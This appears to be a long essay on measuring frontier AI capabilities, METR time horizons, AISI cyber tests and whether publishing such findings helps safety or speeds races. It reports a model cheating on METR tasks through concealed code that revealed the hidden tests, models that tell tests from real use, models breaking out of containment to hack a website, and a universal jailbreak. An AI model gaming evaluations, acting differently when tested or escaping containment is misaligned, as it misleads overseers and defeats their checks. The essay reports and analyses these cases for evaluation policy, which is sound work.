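| Time a skilled person needs | Chance that the model succeeds |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 86% |
| 1 hour | 77% |
| 2 hours | 65% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 35% |
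| 16 hours | 23% |

The same curve gives an 80% horizon. The natural logarithm of 80-to-20 odds is 1.39, which divided by 0.6 is 2.31 doublings. Halving 4 hours 2.31 times gives about 48 minutes, so a business that can't tolerate failure half the time would plan around tasks a fifth as long as the headline figure.

People often misread the result as how long a model can run by itself. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that it refers to how long the task takes a human, and a model may finish the same task much sooner.

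The measure has risen steadily. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In METR's November update, GPT-6 Astra reached about a working week, and the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, according to The Information, as cited by Faisal.

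Developers now use this outside measure too. OpenAI listed it among the external evaluations that supplemented its own tests of GPT-5. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes OpenAI and Anthropic as fighting to beat each other's horizons. This gives METR influence, but also gives the companies a reason to train for the kinds of task METR uses. METR keeps most of the tasks unpublished, which stops models from learning the answers, but companies can still train them on similar problems.

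Critics have two main objections. Marcus thinks human working time is a flawed measure of task difficulty. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people. The second objection matters more for the individual figures than for the trend. If METR's testers were all twice as slow as typical experts, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would be the same.

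The other objection, that the tasks are unrealistic, also casts doubt on the trend. Witkin draws on METR's own list of how the tasks differ from real work: a computer can score every task, no other people or agents are involved, resources are rarely scarce, and few tasks penalize mistakes. If models are improving faster on these tasks than on ordinary work, the chart overstates progress.

Developers' figures now provide some evidence that AI has much shorter horizons on real work than on METR's tasks. Naam finds this in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using figures that OpenAI and Google have published on how their staff use AI. He also calculates that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. A few months of data from one company can't establish a long-term trend, and the tasks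 that staff choose to give an AI may change as it improves. But only the developers can observe this kind of use at scale, so outside tests can't replace their figures on how AI performs in real work.

### Where outside measurement falls short

Outsiders also tend to get less out of a model than its maker can. Sol's first ARC-AGI-3 score is one example, and OpenAI had previously traced low scores to the same kind of harness, the software around a model. A score that is too low may only lead a customer to choose the wrong product, but in a test for dangerous skills it could lead a government to believe an unsafe model is safe. Developers can reduce the problem by sharing what they know, as OpenAI did when it gave METR a guide to the harness for its Codex coding agent for the evaluation of Sol.

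Good measurement also takes time. Epoch's result for o3 came four months after OpenAI's. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic examining the company's claims about how fast its research was speeding up. Anthropic published its system cards for Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 only three weeks apart. An outside result can easily arrive when the model it describes is no longer the company's best.

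Most outsiders can't test a model until its developer releases it, and those with earlier access may need permission to publish. Rodriguez reports that METR saw scores for three internal Anthropic models better than any available to the public. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's evaluations of public models. A trend based on public models lags behind the real frontier, and outsiders don't know by how much.

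Even with full access, METR has been running out of tasks that are hard enough. To place the 50% point precisely, it needs tasks that a model usually fails as well as tasks that it usually solves. Suppose the longest tasks in a set take a person 16 hours and a model succeeds at 80% of them. Its horizon would be about 80 hours if the curve's slope were 0.6, but about 177 hours if the slope were 0.4. The data would hardly help METR choose between these slopes, because the set has no tasks near the length where the curve crosses 50%.

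The uncertainty in METR's published figures has grown accordingly. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes, so the top of the range was less than five times the bottom. For Claude Opus 4.6, the range was 5 to 66 hours, and the top was about 13 times the bottom. Lee reports that METR's David Rein warned that the measurement was "extremely noisy".

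GPT-5.6 Sol was worse still because it cheated. In its June 26, 2026 evaluation, METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with its usual harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden strategy instead of doing the task as intended. In some attempts, Sol's early submissions contained concealed code that revealed the hidden tests. In another task, Sol extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways.

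| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, probably understates what Sol can do, since a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Counting cheating as success overstates its ability, since the model didn't do the work. Discarding the attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that METR most needed, and the resulting interval runs from less than two working days to more than five years of full-time work. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* puts the 11.3-hour figure roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, while the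 highest estimate is nearly seven working weeks. METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

METR still had to judge whether Sol was dangerous. It concluded that the model wasn't far beyond the best existing systems and couldn't fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. That conclusion may well be right, but when METR's own test broke down, it had to rely partly on the developer's figures.

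METR's November update added much longer tasks, which should make the newest models' time horizons easier to measure. But Newsroom America describes the human times for these tasks as estimates. Measuring them directly would be expensive. At the $150 an hour that METR assumed for its contest trial, timing one person on a 200-hour task would cost $30,000, and METR would need to time several people on each task to get a reliable average.

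## What good does public knowledge of capabilities do?

In July 2023 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who ran the Alignment Research Center at the time, argued for publishing the results of outside measurement, even though the work is expensive and the results could help people who want to build more dangerous systems. The center's evaluation team, which later became METR, had described its tests of GPT-4 and Claude without publishing transcripts or the designs of the agents it tested. Christiano thought the team should eventually share much more.

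Christiano was mainly concerned with language model agents, in which a model works inside a harness that lets it take many steps towards a goal. He wanted researchers to share their test tasks, the results for particular agents, and descriptions of what the agents did well or badly. His argument for sharing also covered details of agent design that might slightly improve on the best existing agents, when those details were hard to separate from the results.

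His central claim is that society will handle AI more safely if more people understand what it can do. He guessed that realistic gains in understanding could cut the risk of disaster by tens of percent. If he meant a relative cut, a 30% reduction would lower a 20% risk to 14%. He didn't calculate the figure, because increases in understanding are hard to measure, and he warned that the post wasn't a complete or convincing argument. He also disclosed that he had encouraged the evaluation team's work because he already expected large benefits from it, so he wasn't a neutral judge.

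Christiano expected understanding to matter most over the following few years, when the main danger would be that AI would take people by surprise. More than three years later, there is some evidence for and against each of his reasons.

### Do developers take more care when they know what a model can do?

A company decides how well to guard a model partly by estimating the harm a thief could do with it. Christiano argued that a company that underestimates what its model can do will therefore spend too little on security and other precautions.

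Events in 2025 support him. Several companies released models with stronger safeguards after their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, according to the International AI Safety Report (2026). One was Anthropic, which had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to add stricter safeguards once a model passed certain capability levels. In May 2025 it activated its ASL-3 safeguards, which include programs called classifiers that screen users' requests and the model's replies for dangerous content. In a review of the policy's first two and a half years, Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with pushing the company to develop these classifiers.

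But the companies had run these tests before release, so they would have known the results without publication. The cases show that measuring a model can make its developer more careful, which is only part of what Christiano needs. Publication did help spread the general approach, though other companies copied a published policy rather than a finding about a model. Within months of Anthropic announcing its policy in September 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones, and some companies later added similar classifiers for biology.

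Public measurements matter more when everyone's estimates are too low. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks a time horizon for cyber tasks, much as METR does for software. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated that the horizon at 80% reliability doubled every 8 months. In February 2026 it shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and by May two new models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had significantly outperformed the revised trend. The institute didn't know whether this was a single jump or the start of a faster trend.

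The revision is large enough to matter to anyone planning security a year ahead. The November estimate implies that the horizon grows about 2.8-fold in a year, and the February estimate implies about 5.9-fold. Because AISI published its corrections, companies and governments that had never tested a model could correct their plans too, though it is harder to find a company that says it did.

### Did evidence of dangerous capabilities change policy?

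Christiano expected findings about dangerous capabilities to be a major influence on policy unless a serious incident came first, such as an AI system taking over a data centre. He also thought the findings would have more effect on policy than on investment.

The best test came in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview but gave only selected organisations access. They were to use it to find and fix flaws in important software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company expected such capabilities to spread soon. According to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*, no major developer had judged a model too dangerous to release since OpenAI temporarily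 withheld GPT-2. Cybersecurity experts agreed that the model's abilities mattered, though some doubted the most alarming claims.

Officials in Washington responded quickly to the announcement. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with financial executives. Kevin Hassett, a senior White House economic adviser, suggested licensing AI models roughly as the government approves medicines. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) links the alarm over Mythos to the White House's decision to support some safety measures after all. President Trump signed his executive order on June 2, eight weeks after the announcement.

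The government moved much faster this time than it had before. In February Anthropic had complained that government action on AI safety was slow despite three years of rapid progress in capabilities, and that the priorities had become competitiveness and growth. One vivid finding seems to have prompted more government action than years of rising benchmark scores.

CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, by two analysts at a Washington policy institute, traces the executive order to Mythos but concludes that worries about the model changed the administration's overall approach very little. An earlier draft would have given the government access to the most powerful models for up to 90 days before release, and the final version cut this to 30. Five big developers had already agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body, examine their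 models before release, so the order may have changed little in practice.

Its effect on cyber defence was more concrete. The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse with industry that would find software flaws, check them and distribute repairs. Other agencies also had 30 days to strengthen the defence of federal systems. Unsurprisingly, a finding about software flaws led mostly to work on fixing software, which did nothing to restrict the next model.

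The order also moved some measurement out of public view. It told officials to develop classified tests of cyber capabilities and use them to decide which models the voluntary reviews should cover. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, reports that the advocacy group Protect Democracy sued to see the framework for these reviews. The government released 132 pages of records, but he says they revealed the framework only "very partly". A published finding led the government to measure more, but the public may not learn the results.

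Ten days after the order, the government issued a much tougher directive. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it barred all foreign nationals from using two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company had to disable both for every customer to comply. The letter gave no details of the concern, but Anthropic understood that the government believed it had learned of a way around the safeguards. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the company later restored worldwide access to Fable 5. The finding was about safeguards, but a gap in a safeguard matters more when the model behind it is dangerous. Because the government didn't share its evidence, outsiders couldn't judge whether the shutdown was justified.

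Governments may also respond to the wrong part of a finding. When the Chinese company Moonshot released a strong model, Kimi K3, in July 2026, Bessent and another senior official complained that Chinese developers were "stealing" from American companies by training on their models' outputs. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* argues that they should have worried more about security, because Chinese developers tend to release their models' weights and so could spread dangerous capabilities widely. Christiano was right that evidence of capabilities prompts governments to act, but they won't necessarily act to improve safety.

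### How a careful developer can still be wrong

Christiano also argued that caution isn't enough if a developer underestimates its model. For example, the developer might wrongly assume that the model can't tell a test from real use, or can't find a way around human control.

Developers can no longer safely assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use. The International AI Safety Report states that some models can distinguish the two and change their behaviour accordingly. A developer unaware of this might take good behaviour in a test as proof of good behaviour after release. Publishing such a finding about one company's model alerts other companies that their own models may have learned the same thing.

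An incident at OpenAI is an example of the second. Transformer reports that in July 2026 the company's models broke out of containment during internal tests and hacked into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI had presumably expected the containment to hold.

Outside testers can catch such mistakes before release, as happened with GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI's experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past a model's safeguards on many kinds of forbidden request. OpenAI was relying on those safeguards to release a version of the model to the public. The company said it had fixed the problem and that other outside testers had confirmed the fix, but AISI couldn't verify the final version.

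This is one of the better-documented cases in which an outside test led OpenAI to change a safeguard, although the company could have acted on a private report just as well. But publication let everyone else know that the first version of the safeguards had failed and that AISI hadn't verified the second.

Similar capability findings can lead to different release decisions. AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network has 32 steps and would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public, while OpenAI released GPT-5.5 with filters and gave vetted users fuller access. The companies disagreed less about what their models could do than about how far to trust safeguards, which capability tests don't measure.

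AISI has since reported that models had more success in its simulated attacks. In December 2026 it said that two OpenAI models had completed an attack on a simulated computer network of a company producing sensitive commercial research, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). It's too early to tell whether anyone will change a safeguard or a policy in response.

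### When the evidence isn't clear

Christiano's last reason was that clear information about capabilities leaves fewer respectable arguments for reckless policies. This reason has held up worst, because the evidence has often been unclear.

Anthropic had planned to add safeguards when a model crossed one of its capability thresholds, and to use the evidence to persuade other developers and governments to act. In practice, some models clearly came close to a threshold, but the company couldn't tell whether they had passed it. It added the safeguards anyway as a precaution, but because it was uncertain, it had a weak case for asking others to do the same.

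Biological risk was particularly hard to assess. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing them didn't prove that the risk was high, since someone who gets good answers from a model may still fail in the laboratory. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Kinniment and colleagues found that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

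Cyber findings have probably persuaded more people than biological ones because others can check them. A company that receives a report of a flaw in its software can reproduce the flaw and repair it. Nobody can safely run the equivalent check on a biological weapon. If that explanation is right, Christiano's argument works best for dangers that leave harmless, checkable evidence, and works poorly for biological weapons, one of the dangers people fear most.

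People can disagree about even a precise measurement. METR estimated that an early version of Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours at 50% success. *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*, by thezvi, recounts the debate. The forecaster Peter Wildeford joked that progress had hit a wall, namely people's ability to measure it. Gary Marcus replied that the wall existed only for those who accept frequent failures. Another participant pointed out that the same model's horizon was under 4 hours at 80% success and under 5 minutes at 99%.

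Horizon figures as far apart as 5 minutes and 16 hours can all be correct. Models reliably fail at some short tasks, so even a strong model gets a short horizon when the required success rate is very high. Publishing the whole range helps careful readers, but it also lets alarmed or dismissive readers quote only the figure that suits them.

### False security and the missing plan

Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, was more pessimistic in 2023. When Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy surveyed people working on AI risk about whether to fund better measurements of capabilities, he answered that he had "no idea" whether it would do more good than harm. He accepted that some knowledge of capabilities was probably necessary, but feared that tests would miss the real problems and give people a false sense of security.

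He also doubted that accurate tests would help much, because he didn't think anyone had a workable plan for responding to bad results. When dangerous capabilities appeared, he expected developers either to carry on, perhaps after training away whatever the tests had detected, or to realise they were in serious trouble and slow down drastically. He preferred to start working on hard limits on capabilities immediately.

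The evidence on whether published test results create false security is mixed. A model's good behaviour on a test is less reassuring than it looks if the model can recognise the test. But Anthropic reported that its biology tests had stopped providing reassurance. The danger seems greatest when developers publish a summary saying only that a model stayed below a threshold, as the state laws allow.

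Soares's worry about the missing plan has held up better. Anthropic's original policy committed it to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. Anthropic changed this in version 3, published in February 2026, citing a collective action problem: if one developer paused to add safeguards while less careful ones carried on, the world could end up less safe. Critics read the change as a retreat. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company no longer promises to hold back a potentially unsafe model if a competitor has released one first.

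Anthropic's reasoning may be sound, but it supports Soares's view. The company had written down how it would respond to bad news, and as its models approached the higher levels, it concluded that it couldn't do all of it alone. It had never defined most of the safeguards for those levels. It cites a RAND report, according to which the highest standard of security for a model's weights, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible". A company that wanted to act on a clear warning might therefore be unable to.

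Mythos Preview is the main counterexample. Restricting access to the model while defenders prepared was a workable plan for one kind of danger, at least until OpenAI had a similar model a few weeks later.

If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, the government could suspend the development or deployment of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The government would also need experts to judge that risk, and CAISI's director resigned in July 2026, three months after taking the job.

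None of this is a reason to keep findings secret. A government that learns of a danger late has even less time to make a plan. Soares also thought tests could help people set sensible limits on capabilities and check whether developers obeyed them. His objection applies most strongly to relying on publication alone.

### Is progress in agents good for safety?

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, thought sharing capability findings was still good overall. He objected to Christiano's separate claim that better language model agents might themselves improve safety.

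Christiano reasoned that an agent built from a language model works in steps that people can follow. A supervisor can read its plan, see which subtasks it sets itself and stop it at any of them. Better harnesses would also let developers reach a given level of capability with a weaker model, which he considered less likely to deceive them. If he was right, a published finding that helped someone build a better agent would do less harm, and perhaps some good.

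Habryka thought that the agents of 2023 barely worked and that splitting a task into subtasks seldom beat a well-written prompt. He expected developers to make faster progress with end-to-end reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts whole tasks in a complicated environment and is rewarded for the final result, without anyone approving the steps. He thought agents trained this way would be among the hardest to inspect and make safe.

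He was largely right about the training. OpenAI's o1 in 2024 and DeepSeek's R1 in 2025 learned to reason through large-scale reinforcement learning, and developers now train agents in a similar way on coding and other tasks that a computer can check. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating in METR's tests is what we would expect if training had taught it to prioritise the score over the task, although METR's result doesn't establish the cause.

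But Christiano predicted that models would gain more and more from reasoning in words and using tools, compared with answering at once, and that they would still work in steps people could roughly understand. That has mostly happened. OpenAI's staff read GPT-5.2's private reasoning and discovered that the model had memorised details of a benchmark. This would have been much harder to discover if the model had reasoned without words. Habryka also predicted that such reasoning would become a less faithful record of how models reach their answers, and researchers still disagree about how far that has gone.

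Christiano regarded the claim about agents as independent of his main argument. Someone who accepts that public understanding reduces risk has a reason to publish findings even if better agents are dangerous. But Habryka's objection weakens the case for publishing details of agent design, which seemed acceptable partly because of the safety benefit of better agents.

### The case against secret development

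In AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, from April 2025, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo guessed that the public typically heard of a new capability three to nine months after it first existed inside a company. He defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as an AI system at least as good as the best people at every cognitive task. He expected company leaders to keep such a system secret for longer, because they would fear public anger, competitors and government interference.

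Under such secrecy, only a few dozen people would check whether the system was trustworthy, and a similarly small group would decide which of their warnings to take seriously. Kokotajlo worries most about a system that tries to hide its faults, since missing even one could be catastrophic. Even if the system worked as intended, the few people controlling it would have extraordinary power over everyone else.

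Having more reviewers could make a fault more likely to be caught. If each reviewer has a 1% chance of noticing a particular fault, independently of the others, 30 reviewers have a 26% chance of catching it between them, and 300 have a 95% chance. Real reviewers aren't independent, because they share training and assumptions, so extra people add less than this. Outsiders might still add more than the same number of extra staff, since they are less likely to share the company's blind spots.

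Kokotajlo used to oppose openness because he thought announcing milestones would make rivals race harder. He changed his mind after concluding that they would race about as hard as they could anyway. He also expects the Chinese government to learn of any major breakthrough through spying, and notes that the Soviet Union knew about the Manhattan Project while it was still secret from Congress.

He proposes that once a company reaches certain benchmark scores, it should publish the best results of its internal models and keep them up to date. It should also let at least ten thousand outside researchers use those models under close monitoring, and publish its reasons for believing the models are safe. Employees would be free to criticise these reasons in public. The company would keep the weights and code secret so terrorists couldn't run the models themselves. OpenAI's perplexity series, which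 includes an unreleased model, is a small step towards the first proposal, but no frontier developer has opened its internal models to outsiders on anything like this scale.

One commenter on the essay objected that the proposals would help other American companies a great deal, even if China already knew everything. Internal results would show rivals which research directions worked and help them raise money, and outside access would let them train on the model's outputs. American companies probably don't spy on one another as effectively as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project, so secrecy could still protect one company's lead over the others.

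Another participant replied that this explains why a company wouldn't disclose such information unless its rivals did too, but doesn't show that requiring every company to disclose it would be harmful. He asked whether companies spend more on safety when their rivals are further behind. He also thought investors and people in the industry already mostly know what is happening. Politicians and the public are less informed, and without credible evidence they can dismiss reports of progress as hype.

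The first reader still worried that compulsory openness might mostly move information from careful companies to reckless ones, because companies that spend heavily on keeping secrets may also spend more on safety. He nonetheless agreed that more transparency would probably increase spending on safety, and suggested that the disagreement might be about how much transparency would speed up everyone else.

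## Does publishing capability findings speed up dangerous systems?

Paul Christiano expected that publishing capability findings would make more capable AI systems arrive somewhat sooner, but he thought better public understanding was worth that downside. People who disagree with him mostly think he underestimated the downside.

A published finding could speed up the development of dangerous systems by attracting investors, showing researchers what to work on, or giving developers a test to train their models on. Rivals could also learn from it how close they are to one another and be tempted to take fewer precautions. There is some evidence on each of these effects, but nobody has measured by how many days or months a publication has sped up development.

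### Investors and the time-horizon chart

METR's time-horizon chart is well known outside the field, so it is a good place to look for an effect on investment. The New York Times' *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) reports that Wall Street investors have pored over the chart for signs that the AI boom is fading or speeding up, and repeats the quip that it is holding up the world's stock market. In venture capital firm Sequoia Capital's *2026*, Pat Grady and Sonya Huang wrote that if there is "one exponential curve to bet on", it is the performance of AI agents on long tasks. They extended METR's older doubling time of about seven months to predict that agents could reliably do a full day of an expert's work by 2028 and a century of such work by 2037.

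Investors use the chart to make their case, but they might have invested just as much without it. Grady and Huang also pointed to coding agents that they thought had crossed a threshold in the previous few weeks, and those products would have been on sale even if METR had measured nothing. *How to game the METR plot*, an essay from December 2025, suggests from anecdotes that the chart may have influenced large investment decisions, but its author acknowledges having "not been in any boardrooms".

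*Measuring is not enough anymore*, a June 2026 essay by someone who had written one of METR's test tasks, goes further and argues that METR's chart has become a kind of self-fulfilling prophecy for AI, like Moore's law for computer chips. Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a steady rate. Gordon Moore said in 2000 that it had become self-fulfilling because chip companies knew they would fall behind if they moved more slowly. The essay also argues that companies and investors get more use from METR's chart than the public does, since ordinary people learn what AI can do by using it.

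A METR researcher, speaking personally, has said that if the chart's main effect were on investment, companies would ask METR how to make their models work independently for longer, large customers would choose suppliers by time horizon, and company plans would leak with targets such as a 16-hour horizon by the second quarter. The researcher said the world doesn't look like this. That is only mild evidence, because outsiders wouldn't necessarily hear of such plans.

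The timing doesn't settle whether the chart sped up development either. METR published it in March 2025, so, as one reader of the June essay pointed out, it can't have hastened any model released before then. The doubling time has since fallen from about seven months to between three and four. The chart may have spurred developers to move faster, but the change could also come from training models to reason through reinforcement learning, which developers had begun in 2024, before the chart was published.

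Careful measurement can also discourage investors. In a 2025 trial, METR found that software developers using AI tools believed they were about 20% faster when they were actually 19% slower, and sceptics took this as proof that AI coding was mostly hype. METR later estimated that by then the tools were making developers about 20% faster.

Christiano argued that published findings mainly inform people outside the field, because those who build models already have a feel for what the models can do. That is a good reason to think a test score teaches developers little. But most investors are also outside the field, and they fund developers, so a score by itself probably speeds up development mainly by attracting investment. Christiano agreed that most of the effect would come through investment, but he expected it to be modest because many people were already advancing AI about as fast as the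 supply of chips and trained scientists allowed.

### Research that follows a published result

Researchers can also learn from a result that an approach works before they know how it works. Anthropic is cautious about demonstrating frontier capabilities because of this worry, and people often cite OpenAI's o1 as an example. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024 along with its scores on mathematics and coding tests. It said it had used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason before answering, but it kept the details of the training secret and hid the model's full reasoning from users. DeepSeek showed a preview of its own reasoning model ten weeks later. In January 2025 it released R1, which matched o1 on several of the same tests.

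OpenAI's scores and its hint about reinforcement learning may have led DeepSeek to try the same approach. DeepSeek may also have already been working on it, which would help explain how it had a preview ready in ten weeks. The dates are consistent with both explanations. In either case, keeping the method secret gave OpenAI a lead of only a few months. Keeping the scores secret as well might not have lengthened that lead, because OpenAI was selling access to o1 and anyone could test it.

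A finding about an unreleased model is a better test, because rivals can't learn it by using the product. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview's cyber skills in April 2026, and within weeks OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which could complete the same simulated network attack. OpenAI couldn't have planned and trained a new frontier model in a few weeks, so it must have been far into developing GPT-5.5 before the announcement. This is one case, but it suggests that the leading developers advance in parallel and don't need one another's announcements to know what to try.

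The clearest documented case of a finding inspiring a new system is Auto-GPT, an early program that had a language model pursue a goal by setting itself one task after another. *Managing risks of our own work* (2023), by ARC Evals, the team that later became METR, reports that Auto-GPT's creator got the idea from a description of the team's tests in OpenAI's system card for GPT-4. The team thought somebody would soon have built something similar anyway, since the developers of LangChain, a toolkit for such agents, had already started independently. Auto-GPT also didn't work very well, so the description probably sped up development very little.

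Christiano made a similar argument about chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Several people discovered it independently within two months of GPT-3's release in 2020. If many people are about to have the same idea, publishing it changes little. He also thought that recent progress had come mostly from larger models and more efficient training, which didn't require detailed knowledge of what existing models did badly.

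A reply to critics in *Could someone who thinks capabilities benchmarks are safety work explain the basic* argues that frontier developers already have plenty of internal benchmarks, so a public one mostly helps everyone else see how fast those developers are moving. This is true up to a point, but OpenAI commissioned 300 FrontierMath problems from Epoch AI and helped to create SWE-bench Verified, so even a leading developer evidently has use for more good tests. One participant in *Is benchmarking AI capabilities positive EV*, a 2026 discussion, says that benchmarks slightly speed up AI development, partly by providing better tools for measuring progress.

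### Tests as training targets

If a computer can grade a task, a developer can also train a model on it. If the model memorises the answers, its score is misleading, as with SWE-bench Verified. People who fear acceleration worry instead that such training makes the model better at the tasks.

METR's suite is a particular concern because it measures how well a model can carry out long projects by itself, mostly in software and AI research. One critic called it nearly the last benchmark they would want developers to optimise, since a model that excelled at it could help build its successor. An employee of a frontier developer replied that companies care about long tasks and AI research for their own reasons, not because of METR's benchmark. But journalists describe the companies as competing over their METR scores. Both accounts may be accurate if the score matters more to the people who announce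 a model than to those who choose its training tasks.

A little training could change the score. According to *How to game the METR plot*, the best models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, and METR's suite had only 14 tasks of that length. Suppose practice on similar problems raises the number of these tasks a model passes from 7 to 9, or from 50% to 64%. If those 14 tasks alone determined the horizon, this would nearly double it, assuming a slope of 0.6 per doubling, as in the earlier example of a 4-hour horizon. The rest of the suite would reduce the effect, but passing two more tasks could still bring a developer a lot of publicity.

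METR can make this harder by keeping tasks private and adding more of them, but a large, varied set of realistic tasks is also more valuable as training material if it leaks. METR (2026) estimates that measuring the horizon at 99% reliability would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths. To discourage competition over the results, METR has no leaderboard and didn't colour the models by company in its original chart. The METR researcher mentioned more drastic measures, such as publishing less often or making a worse benchmark, but didn't find them appealing.

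### Two models of a race

Publishing a capability finding could make a future system more dangerous even if it doesn't make that system arrive sooner. A company that learns its rival is close behind may skip safety work to stay ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to work out when this would happen.

In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score wins. Its AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between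 the teams. When e is 1, a team regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues then find the equilibrium, the set of choices where no team can gain by changing only its own. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the winner's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by the enmity e, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and accepts a 70% chance of disaster. If it were more careful, the second team could overtake it by cutting its own precautions.

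If each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take more risks. With two teams and an enmity of 1, each chooses a safety level of half its capability, up to the maximum. The stronger team always wins, so the outcome is very dangerous only if both teams are weak. The table gives the chance of disaster with two teams, calculated from the formulas in the paper. A larger μ means that differences in capability matter more relative to cutting precautions.

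| Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (μ) | Teams know nothing | Each team knows its own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams don't know even their own capability, but a developer that tests its own models does know, so its decision about publishing is between the last two columns. When enmity is 1, letting rivals see each other's capability never lowers the risk and can nearly triple it. When enmity is 0.5 and μ is 1, it lowers the risk from 56% to 42%, because a weak team no longer takes chances to beat a rival whose capability it has to guess.

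These results depend heavily on the assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replace it with a race between two states in which luck plays a part. If k is a state's performance (its capability minus its safety level, as before), then the first state's chance of winning is:

P(1 wins) = e^(m × k₁) / (e^(m × k₁) + e^(m × k₂))

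Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, not enmity, and m is the race's decisiveness, or how reliably a lead in performance produces victory. If m is 0, the race is a coin toss. With a lead of 0.1, the state ahead wins about 52% of the time when m is 1, 65% when m is 6 and 99% when m is 50. Armstrong and colleagues' model is the extreme case in which m is infinite.

When luck matters, cutting precautions only slightly improves a state's chance of winning but still brings the full increase in the risk of disaster. Two well-matched states that can see each other's capability therefore become much more careful as m falls. If capabilities are private, they become more careful only slowly. In the example Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when m is above 6. Even at m = 6, the race is so decisive that a state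 that dropped every precaution would beat an equally capable state that kept them all 99.8% of the time.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner's precautions matter, since a losing state may cause an accident during its own tests. This makes the race more dangerous whatever the states know about each other. So public information can be the safer condition because of the role of luck, not because of the loser's accidents.

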